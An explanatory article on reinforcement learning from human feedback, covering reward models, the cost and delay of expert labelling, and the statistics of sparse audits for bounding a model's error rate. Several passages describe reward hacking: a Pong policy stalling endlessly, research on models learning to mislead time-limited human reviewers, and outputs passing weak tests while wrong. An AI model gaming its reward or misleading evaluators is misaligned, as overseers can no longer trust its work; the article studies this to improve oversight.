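# Human Labelling Limits and Sparse Audits in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

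## How human feedback trains a model, and where people check its work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. Developers use it when they can recognise a good result, such as a helpful answer, a faithful summary or a simulated robot's backflip, but cannot write a formula for one. The method became widely known in late 2022 through OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in November 2026, describes it as one of three main ways of finishing a language model's training, along with imitation of example answers and training on automatic checks.

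People can check only a small share of what a model produces during training, and they misjudge some of what they check. The method's value therefore depends on how likely it is that someone checks a wrong output, that the fault is visible in the material the reviewer has, and that the reviewer recognises it. That likelihood depends on where in the process people review the model's work, which they do less often than the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" suggests.

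### From choices to scores

The process starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. During training this model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Developers give it a prompt, sample two or more outputs, and ask a person which is best. The person's answer is a label, meaning a human judgement of a model output that is used in training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to text, collected choices because people had trouble giving consistent numerical scores. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models that ChatGPT was patterned on, contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise choices,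 so one reading of the prompt yields many labels, though these labels are far from independent.

The labels then train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model with a new final layer. To connect its numbers to people's choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If output A has the score $r_A$ and output B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

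$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 0 gives an even chance. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each label, the training loss increases by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. When the difference is 1, a label for A adds 0.31 and a label for B adds 1.31, so the labels that the model rated less probable change the scores more.

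The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. A score alone therefore doesn't show whether an answer is correct. When a labeller prefers the less bad of two wrong answers, that choice raises the score of a wrong answer, and the resulting data doesn't show that either answer is wrong.

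### Training against the scores

In the next stage of training, the policy generates many complete outputs, called rollouts. The reward model scores each rollout, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Normally no person reads the rollouts at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on 33,000 prompts with human rankings, then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments used 60,000 human comparisons for 2 million training episodes.

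The policy does not simply chase the highest score. Its training objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the set $D$, $y$ is an output, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For a single output, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made an output ten times as likely, the penalty lowers that output's score by about 0.23. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

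According to Ziegler and colleagues, one reason for the penalty is to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. The reward model learned from outputs of a particular kind, so its scores for very different outputs are unreliable. But the penalty only limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, and a policy can stay close to that point and still be wrong. Lambert reports that many recent reasoning models are trained without the penalty, partly because their training runs are longer and their rewards are harder to exploit.

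Another way to keep the reward model valid is to keep collecting labels on outputs from the current policy or a close predecessor, which researchers call on-policy data. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts, their labellers preferred the policy trained with these fresh labels 71% of the time over one trained only with labels on the original model's outputs. On simpler tasks involving writing style, fresh labels made no clear difference. Even so, most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT were between outputs from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

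### Why labelling under 1% counted as a success

Researchers recognised the shortage of human judgement as a problem before they applied human feedback to language models. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called the problem scalable oversight: ensuring that a system behaves safely when its designers have only limited access to the true objective. In their example of an office-cleaning robot, the true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. Training therefore has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as "is there any visible dirt on the floor?" Designers must make good use of limited oversight, for instance by combining a few thorough evaluations with frequent use of an imperfect substitute.

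Amodei and colleagues also proposed a formal version called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on its performance across all of them. The visible episodes might be chosen at random, or the system might request the ones it would learn most from. They expected this training to discourage a robot from hiding a mess under the rug, because the user's easily obtained reaction then no longer predicts the result of a thorough evaluation. The argument holds only if the thorough evaluation, however rare, reliably finds the hidden mess.

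A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a policy could learn from human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. The system ran three processes at once: the policy acted in a simulated environment, people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its behaviour, and a reward model learned from the comparisons and supplied the reward.

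On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. For seven Atari games, the researchers used 5,500 comparisons. Each comparison covered two 25-step clips, so the labels covered at most 275,000 of a run's 50 million steps, or about 0.5%. The Atari results were more mixed, though the policy learned substantially in most of the games. The researchers also used about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to train a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward function.

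Christiano and colleagues presented the sparseness of the human feedback as their achievement. Deep reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to score in full. A learned reward model cut the human part by a factor of roughly 1,000, until labels cost about as much as the computing. They argued that reducing the cost of labels further would already bring diminishing returns.

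The result is well supported for tasks of that kind, in which a clip of a second or two usually shows whether the policy is doing well. In the same experiments, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be confusing. When all the labels came from the beginning of training, a policy playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, so the same volley went on endlessly. The researchers could see these failures because the games have a true score.

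They also allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the better clip never exceeds 95%. This correction covers random errors, which favour neither clip, but not a habit of approving one particular kind of wrong output.

Scalable oversight has since acquired a second meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A shortage of ability calls for a different remedy than a shortage of time, because more time does little to help a reviewer who cannot follow a proof. The shortage of time remains a problem too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites both definitions and reports finding no literature on scaling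 human oversight itself to large volumes of AI output.

### Three different rewards

So far, "reward" has meant several things. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three of them in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and their programming experiment has a concrete example of each.

| Reward | What it measures | In the programming experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle reward | What the developers truly want | The program passes every test for the problem, 34 on average |
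| Human reward | What one person with limited time approves | A student with 10 minutes judges the program correct |
| Proxy reward | What a reward model, or another cheap stand-in, predicts that people would approve | The program passes the two simplest tests |

The researchers lacked enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they used a proxy based on two easy tests, modelled on a pilot study in which reviewers wrote two or three simple tests per program. The proxy's results correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as one reviewer's verdicts matched another's (0.63). The true (oracle) reward correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at only 0.49.

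Every problem in the following sections is a gap between two of these rewards. The oracle and human rewards differ when people approve wrong outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces these mistakes to limited time, attention or care, to information missing from what reviewers see, and to tasks that are hard to judge even with full information and extra time. The human and proxy rewards differ when the reward model mispredicts the human reward. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the oracle reward falls or stalls.

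More labels can narrow the gap between the proxy and the human reward, but they do little for the gap between the human and the oracle reward if the new labels repeat the old mistakes. The labels also depend on who gives them. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors, and wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly those labellers and the researchers, and not to broader human values.

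### When an automatic check supplies the reward

For some tasks, a program can check the model's work. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes training on "verifiable rewards", in which an automatic verifier compares the model's answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This replaces the human labeller, and it has improved models' reasoning in mathematics and programming. But a model can still earn reward for work that isn't what people want, since code can pass all the available tests and fail on inputs that the tests leave out.

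Reward models and test suites are both weak checks. A weak check is a test that takes few resources to run, that developers apply to every rollout, and that can accept wrong outputs. An output that passes the weak check but fails the intended task is an accepted error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) expresses a checker's leniency as the probability that it rewards a response given that the response is incorrect. The number of accepted errors also depends on how often the policy produces wrong answers of the kind that pass.

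The average reward doesn't distinguish accepted errors from correct answers either. If the verifier passes 90% of a model's outputs, the average reward is 0.9 whether 88% of outputs are correct and 2% are accepted errors, or 50% are correct and 40% are accepted errors. Training on this reward therefore doesn't favour the first case over the second.

People therefore have a different job in this kind of training. They write the reference answers and tests beforehand, and afterwards they look for errors the verifier missed. This second task is an audit, a more careful and expensive check of a chosen output. Moya and colleagues define it as revealing whether a response the verifier accepted is truly correct, which the verifier's verdict alone doesn't show. People can also audit the verifier itself. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that close to half of the reward leaking through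 weak tests went to programs with real bugs, and recommends examining the tests before training begins.

The assumption that an audit reveals the truth is an idealisation. If the auditor is a person who has ten minutes and usually writes two simple tests, the audit costs more but only produces the human reward again.

### What a guarantee would have to state

A guarantee about a trained model would be an upper bound, with a stated confidence, on how often the model is wrong. For example: with 95% confidence, this model gives a wrong answer to at most 2% of prompts of this kind. In symbols, if $R^*$ is the oracle reward, equal to 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the error rate of the policy is

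$$\varepsilon(\pi) = P_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\,(R^*(x,y) = 0)$$

and a guarantee is a procedure that produces a number $u$ such that $\varepsilon(\pi) \le u$ holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. In the example $u$ is 0.02 and $\delta$ is 0.05.

The definition uses the oracle reward, so neither a high score from the reward model nor a high approval rate among hurried reviewers satisfies it. It applies to the final policy, while many of the labels describe earlier versions. It covers only prompts from $D$. Showing that training lowers the error rate is a weaker result, because the rate can fall and still be high.

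Sparse audits could support such a guarantee by catching errors or by estimating the error rate, and they are much better suited to estimating the rate. Suppose a run contains 1,000 wrong outputs, people audit a random 1% of all outputs, and reviewers recognize seven out of every ten wrong outputs they see. On average the audits catch seven errors and let 993 through, so they are nearly useless as a filter. They may still give quite a good estimate of the error rate, depending on how many outputs people audit and how many errors the reviewers miss.

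## Why human labels are slow and expensive

The number of model outputs people can check depends on how much each judgement costs and how long it takes. Both vary widely between tasks. When Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips, each comparison took a person about four seconds. A software engineer checking whether a program is correct may need ten minutes or an hour, and earns much more per minute.

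### What goes into the price of a label

The reviewer's pay is only the starting point. Developers usually hire reviewers through a vendor, which keeps part of the money. They may want several people to judge the same output, and they throw some of the finished labels away. Putting these together gives

$$\text{cost per usable label} = \frac{\text{hourly pay} \times \text{hours per judgement} \times \text{judgements per output}}{\text{share of price paid to reviewers} \times \text{share of labels kept}}$$

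Suppose a software engineer earns $120 an hour and takes 10 minutes per judgement, so each judgement earns the engineer $20. If the vendor passes on two thirds of what the client pays, the client pays $30. Having three engineers judge each output raises the cost to $90, and discarding a quarter of the labels raises it to $120 per usable label. With the same vendor share and discard rate, a single generalist who earns $24 an hour and takes one minute costs the client 80 cents per usable label. The engineers' label costs 150 times as much because it requires five times the hourly pay, ten times as long per judgement and three times as many judgements, and these factors multiply. The pay rates and the vendor's share are close to real figures from 2026, while the repeats and discards are assumptions.

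The formula leaves out recruitment and training, which a developer pays for before the first label arrives. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired roughly 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. A screening test measured how well applicants handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. The researchers then trained those they selected, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small to stay in close contact with people who did the work full time.

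This team of 40 contractors produced example answers for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000, or roughly 325 answers and 825 rankings per person. If each ranking took 10 minutes, the rankings alone would have taken 5,500 hours, about 140 per contractor. That is manageable for 40 people, but it covers only the reward model's training data, not the rollouts that the policy produced afterwards.

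To save money, Ouyang and colleagues usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, although their labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Adding labellers is an expensive way to reduce errors. If each labeller independently picks the better output 75% of the time, a majority of three picks it 84% of the time and a majority of five 90%. Tripling the cost therefore removes a little over a third of the errors, and fewer if labellers tend to make the same mistakes.

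The researchers also generally told contractors to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for. This keeps guesses out of the data, but it makes humans less likely to check outputs on difficult subjects. The obvious remedy is to hire experts.

### What experts earn and what developers spend

In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The rate was $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Pay also varies by vendor. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the vendors' public job boards, compared roles open to US residents on December 4, 2026. In law, medicine and finance, advertised pay ranged from $24 an hour at one vendor to $300 at another. In the typical kind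 of work, the best-paying vendor offered 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying.

Advertised rates also exaggerate what most contractors take home. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (November 2025) described bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors who in some cases earned hundreds of dollars an hour for this work. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives rates of $20 to $185 an hour at the vendor Mercor, and up to $1,000 at its competitor Surge AI for startup chief executives and venture capitalists. Mercor was then paying out more than $1.5 million a day. A few months later, Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reported that Mercor paid around 30,000 people by the hour. That works out to about $50 per person per day, so most of them must have worked few hours, earned well below the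 advertised rates, or both.

The total sums are still large, even for a single vendor. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that, or $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor's biggest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

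*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents, adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. That would be around $410 million for the half-year, enough for about 4 million hours of work at an average of $100 an hour. Some of those hours don't produce labels in the sense used here, because Mercor's contractors also help evaluate finished models.

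Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, expects demand to keep rising. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), which announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, he argues that the need for specialised knowledge compounds as models grow more capable. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because once a model rarely makes mistakes that a generalist can spot, more of the remaining mistakes need an expert. The workforce is also shifting towards experts, who now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS. Still, Mercor is also preparing for a market with less human feedback. In July 2026 it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a startup that builds simulated software environments in which models can learn from the results of their actions.

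### Why labels arrive late and go stale

Even a developer that can afford human labels can't always get them quickly. Lambert describes how developers usually buy preference data, using a fairly small contract of about $500,000 as his example. The developer first has to find a vendor with available workers, and vendors tend to favour clients with large budgets or famous names. Developers have to book work in high-demand areas, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. A developer that later wants to delay collection by a month may be unable to, because the vendor has already scheduled its workers around the original date.

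The developer and vendor then agree on instructions, which are long documents covering many priorities and borderline cases. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. The early batches partly help narrow down the goals and method, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of them for poor quality. If it discards half of each of the first two batches and a tenth of each of the other four, it loses 23% of the labels it bought, or about $117,000 of a $500,000 contract.

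By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. For this to happen, the developer needs its training code and evaluations ready before the first batch arrives. Lambert warns that an inexperienced team may see no improvement and still have to keep collecting labels through the last weeks on outputs from a model it doesn't trust. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used to train a final model.

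The delay matters because preference labels need to be on-policy, meaning that they compare outputs like those the policy currently produces. Labels collected in March remain correct in June, but by then the policy may no longer produce similar answers. Suppose 0.1% of the outputs sent to labellers cite an invented source. A set of 10,000 labelled outputs would contain about ten examples, probably too few for the reward model to learn how bad invented sources are. If the reward model scores such outputs slightly too highly, training could raise their frequency to 5%. A fresh sample of 10,000 outputs would then contain about 500 examples, compared with about ten in the old set.

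Training can change a policy much faster than a vendor can deliver labels. If each training step takes 10 minutes, a run of 40 steps finishes in under seven hours, while the next batch of labels may be a week away. Developers therefore alternate between collecting labels and training. Lambert mentions that Meta collected data in 14 stages for Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023. At one batch a week, that would take more than three months.

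How much stale labels harm training is less certain. Lambert says that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, and Ziegler and colleagues found a clear benefit from fresh labels on only some of their tasks. Some human work also does not go stale. Lambert notes that written example answers do not need to be on-policy, partly because developers use them to train a base model directly. A correct reference answer to a mathematics problem also stays usable however much the policy changes.

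### The hours needed to read a whole training run

A small training run with 40 steps and 256 rollouts per step produces 10,240 rollouts. The table shows how long human reviewers would take to read all of them and how much they would be paid at $120 an hour. It covers short reviews like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment and 50-minute reviews, a realistic length for careful work on code.

| Audit coverage | Rollouts | Time at 10 minutes each | Pay | Time at 50 minutes each | Pay |
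|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,240 | 1,707 hours | $205,000 | 8,533 hours | $1,024,000 |
| 10% | 1,024 | 171 hours | $20,500 | 853 hours | $102,400 |
| 1% | 102 | 17 hours | $2,000 | 85 hours | $10,200 |

These figures exclude any vendor's share, repeated judgements and training. Even so, one person would need most of a working year to review every output at 10 minutes each. A team of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, could finish in just over a week, but only if all the outputs were available at once. If the policy had to wait for the team's verdicts after every step, reviewing would add 64 minutes to each step, or more than five hours with the longer reviews. Reviewing only 1% of the outputs would make the work affordable.

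This run is tiny by commercial training standards. The number of reviewers also seems unlikely to grow as fast as the volume of output, and software development offers some evidence that it doesn't. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* compared code review in open-source AI projects in early 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with code review in late 2025 to mid-2026. The data cover 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter.

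The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code at the end of the period than at the start. Meanwhile, human reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Together, these figures imply that a contributor who submits 2.83 times as much code gets between 1.0 and 1.3 times as many comments overall. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by an average over all projects, but it is consistent with reviewers spreading a nearly fixed amount of attention over much more code.

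The share of changes that got a review stayed at about 80% for code without detected AI use, so a project that tracked only this share would not have noticed a problem. For 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, people reviewed fewer than 30% of changes, down from about half in early 2024. The drop was smaller, to a median of 40%, among projects that were active throughout.

Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because reviewers may have had less to object to or automated tools may have caught the simple problems first. The study could detect AI use only where contributors left traces of it, so some of the "other" changes were probably also AI-written. Open-source projects also differ from AI companies, though Anthropic has made a similar prediction about its own work. It expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review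 code as fast as its model Claude writes it.

### Whether human data costs more than computing

Views on how much labels matter to a developer's budget have changed over time. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues reduced the cost of labels to about that of computing. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that their data collection and training, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent training GPT-3, the model they started from. Zhu and Kang, however, estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that in 2024 the industry spent 3.1 times as much on labelling as on the marginal cost of computing.

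The labelling figure is the sum of estimated revenues of major vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. The computing figure is the sum of the reported costs of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

The revenue and computing totals don't cover the same things. Vendors' revenue includes every label that their clients bought, even for failed experiments and data that nobody used. The computing total counts only the final training run of each chosen model, and Zhu and Kang say that it leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. Adding the computing for failed experiments would lower the ratio, possibly below one. Vendors' revenue also leaves out labellers whom developers employ directly, but includes sales to customers who don't train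 leading models. The estimate supports the claim that labels cost more than a final training run, but doesn't show that developers spend more on people than on computing overall.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. Total spending on labelling can hardly have grown 88-fold, because if the 2024 total was between $1 billion and $2 billion, the whole market would have been worth only $11 million to $23 million in 2023. Zhu and Kang attribute the figure largely to Mercor, whose annualised revenue reportedly grew from $1 million to $100 million, and they don't expect such growth to continue.

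Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume a price of $100 per label. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 training samples and $500,000 of computing. At $100 each, the samples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing, though Zhu and Kang concede that this is what the data would cost if people had labelled it. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 samples and $360 of computing, so labels would have cost 167 times as much as the computing. Zhu and Kang point out that human data would still cost more than computing if the true price were $10 per label. The two costs would be equal at about $3.57 per sample for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. An expert's judgement costs more than that, but a generalist's quick choice may not, and a sample generated by another model could be cheaper still.

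For this kind of training, the price mostly covers problems and answers prepared in advance. Checking the model's attempts would cost extra. If an engineer paid $120 an hour spent 10 minutes checking one attempt for each of MiniMax-M1's 140,000 samples, the work would cost $2.8 million, more than five times the cost of the computing.

### Choosing a few labels well

All these costs fall if a developer needs fewer human labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a language model label everything and asking people only about the cases it probably got wrong. With about 6% or 7% of the usual human labels, this method produced training data as good as a full set. At 6%, a dataset of 161,000 comparisons would need roughly 9,700 human labels, saving about $120,000 at 80 cents a label or $18 million at $120.

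The method finds likely mistakes by looking for labels that don't fit the general pattern. A language model (GPT-4o or its smaller version in most experiments) first chooses the better output in every pair. The researchers train a reward model on these choices, use it to score both outputs in each pair, and subtract the rejected output's score from the chosen output's score. A large positive difference means the choice fits what the reward model learned from the rest of the data. A difference near or below zero suggests that the pair is hard or the label is wrong.

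The researchers sort the pairs by this difference. They reverse the most strongly negative labels without asking anyone, and send the next pairs to people. They then train a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels that fit the pattern well, leaving out many of the doubtful ones. They repeat each human label four times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. Then they sort the pairs again and start another round. The main experiments used a quarter of each dataset. In each round, people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset.

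Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons between assistant answers, and TL;DR, OpenAI's collection of comparisons between summaries of online posts. Accuracy is how often the reward model picked the output marked as preferred in the reference label.

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
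| Share of human labels used | 6% | 7% |
| Improvement per human label, compared with random selection | 15.9 times | 5.3 times |

The method depended on its human labels. In a separate test that started from the smaller model's labels, five rounds without human input raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while the full method reached 87.7%. Policies trained on the full method's data also did slightly better than policies trained on all the human labels, as judged by another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HH-RLHF, they beat the same baseline 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those trained on the human labels.

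But Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for their experiments. When the method called for a human label, they took it from a corrected version of the existing dataset. To make the corrections, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that contradicted the model's predictions, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. They then treated the corrected labels as the truth in all the experiments. They did this because the original labels contain many mistakes, and policies trained on the corrected labels did win more often. However, the correction makes the problem easier, because it removes the labels that are hardest for a reward model to predict. It also requires the full set of human labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

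The simulated labellers were therefore always right and answered at once, even on hard pairs. Real reviewers would get only the hard pairs. If these took five times as long as average, 6% of the labels would take 30% of the total labelling time. Each round would also add a wait for people to finish, which is partly why Xu and colleagues recommend larger, less frequent batches. The pairs came from fixed datasets, so the experiments don't show whether the saving would last as a policy changes and its labels go stale.

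Errors that the AI labeller makes consistently are harder to deal with. If it regularly prefers a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model learns this as a general pattern, and the wrong labels end up among those that fit best. People see almost none of these pairs. To check for such misalignment, they judge a small sample of the best-fitting pairs before the first round, less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs in HH-RLHF. Xu and colleagues found no major disagreement in these samples in their experiments, but a sample of that size could easily miss an error that affects one pair in a thousand.

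## What checking a small sample of outputs can show

Xu and colleagues' check for misalignment would cover at most about 160 pairs. If an error affects one pair in a thousand, a random sample of that size has only a 15% chance of including an example of it. The same arithmetic limits what a developer can conclude from any small random audit of a model's outputs.

### The chance of catching an error

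Suppose a policy gives wrong outputs at a rate $p$, and a reviewer who always recognises an error checks $n$ outputs chosen at random. Each check has a probability of $1-p$ of landing on a correct output. If the checks are independent, all of them land on correct outputs with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of catching at least one error is

$$P(\text{at least one error caught}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

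Audit coverage is the share of outputs that people audit. In the small training run of 10,240 rollouts, 102 audits would give a coverage of 1%. Those audits would have a 64% chance of catching at least one error if 1% of the outputs were wrong, but only about a 10% chance if 0.1% were.

The total number of outputs does not appear in the formula. A random sample of 3,000 gives as much information about the error rate of 100 million outputs (0.003% coverage) as about that of 100,000 (3% coverage). Coverage does affect whether anyone will catch a particular wrong output.

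The simple formula assumes that the same item can be checked twice, so it needs a correction when people check a large part of a small batch without repeats. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives the corrected formula and applies it to a consignment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. A perfect test on half of them would catch at least one infection 88% of the time, compared with 78% under the simple formula. Developers can check only a small share of outputs, so the difference is negligible for them.

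### What a clean sample rules out

An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this when some were reporting series of operations without complications. They recommended a rule they credit to Hanley: after $n$ cases without a complication, the risk could still be as high as $3/n$, provided $n$ is above 30.

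This "rule of three" follows from the formula above. The aim is to find the error rate at which a clean sample would be a 5% fluke, so that

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. After 300 checks with no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below 0.1%. With the 102 checks from the small training run, we can be confident only that it is below 2.9%.

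The 95% describes the procedure. If the true rate were 0.1% or more, at most one in twenty samples of 3,000 outputs would contain no failures. The probability that this particular policy is below 0.1% also depends on what people had reason to believe before the audit, so it need not be 95%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift such beliefs. If a model's failure rate is either still 0.1% or has fallen to 0.05%, a clean run of 520 tests is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, which is very weak evidence of a fall. Shifting the odds tenfold would take 4,602 clean tests. An audit therefore needs considerably fewer samples to support an upper bound than to support a claim that training has halved the error rate.

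Many audits find errors, which raises the upper bound. One error in 3,000 checks raises it from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and three errors raise it to 0.26%. The standard tool for such cases is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives exact limits for any number of errors. Kaur applies it to a test of Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The interval for the true share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower limit is often less informative for rare failures, because it stays at zero until the sample is large enough to contain one.

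All these numbers assume independent checks. In the Claude 2 test, Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Because the published count covers prompts, Kaur notes, nobody can work out from it how often a single response was harmful. Reinforcement learning creates the same problem when a policy generates several rollouts per prompt. A common correction divides the sample size by

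$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of outputs per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If 3,000 audited rollouts come from 300 prompts, ten each, with a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 1,580 independent checks, and a clean audit gives a bound of 0.19%. If all ten rollouts always succeed or fail together, the audit is worth 300 checks and the bound is 1%. Kaur describes this correction as a rough approximation when failures are rare, but clustering always makes a clean sample more likely and therefore weaker evidence.

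### When reviewers miss errors

Veterinary authorities face a similar problem when they want to declare a herd or a country free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* that certainty would require a perfect test of every animal. Instead, the authorities choose a low level of infection and calculate how likely they would be to detect it if it were present. The simplest version of this calculation assumes that the test is perfect and that every animal is equally likely to be infected and equally likely to be tested. Meletis and colleagues say these assumptions usually fail.

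Random selection takes care of the last assumption, but it does nothing about an imperfect test. In an audit, the test is a reviewer with a certain sensitivity $s$, the probability that a reviewer who checks a wrong output marks it as wrong. A check now catches an error only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability $p \times s$. *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures*, an assessment of how to control foot-and-mouth disease, makes the same kind of substitution when it calculates how many animals to sample. For an audit, the formulas become

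$$P(\text{at least one error caught}) = 1-(1-ps)^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad p \lesssim \frac{3}{n s}$$

The table shows the effect of different sensitivities. The costs assume that an engineer earns $20 for each 10-minute check.

| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 3,000 clean checks | Checks for a 95% chance of catching an error when 0.1% of outputs are wrong | Pay for those checks |
|---|---|---|---|
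| 100% | 0.10% | 2,995 | $60,000 |
| 70% | 0.14% | 4,279 | $86,000 |
| 30% | 0.33% | 9,985 | $200,000 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 29,956 | $599,000 |
| 0% | None | No number is enough | |

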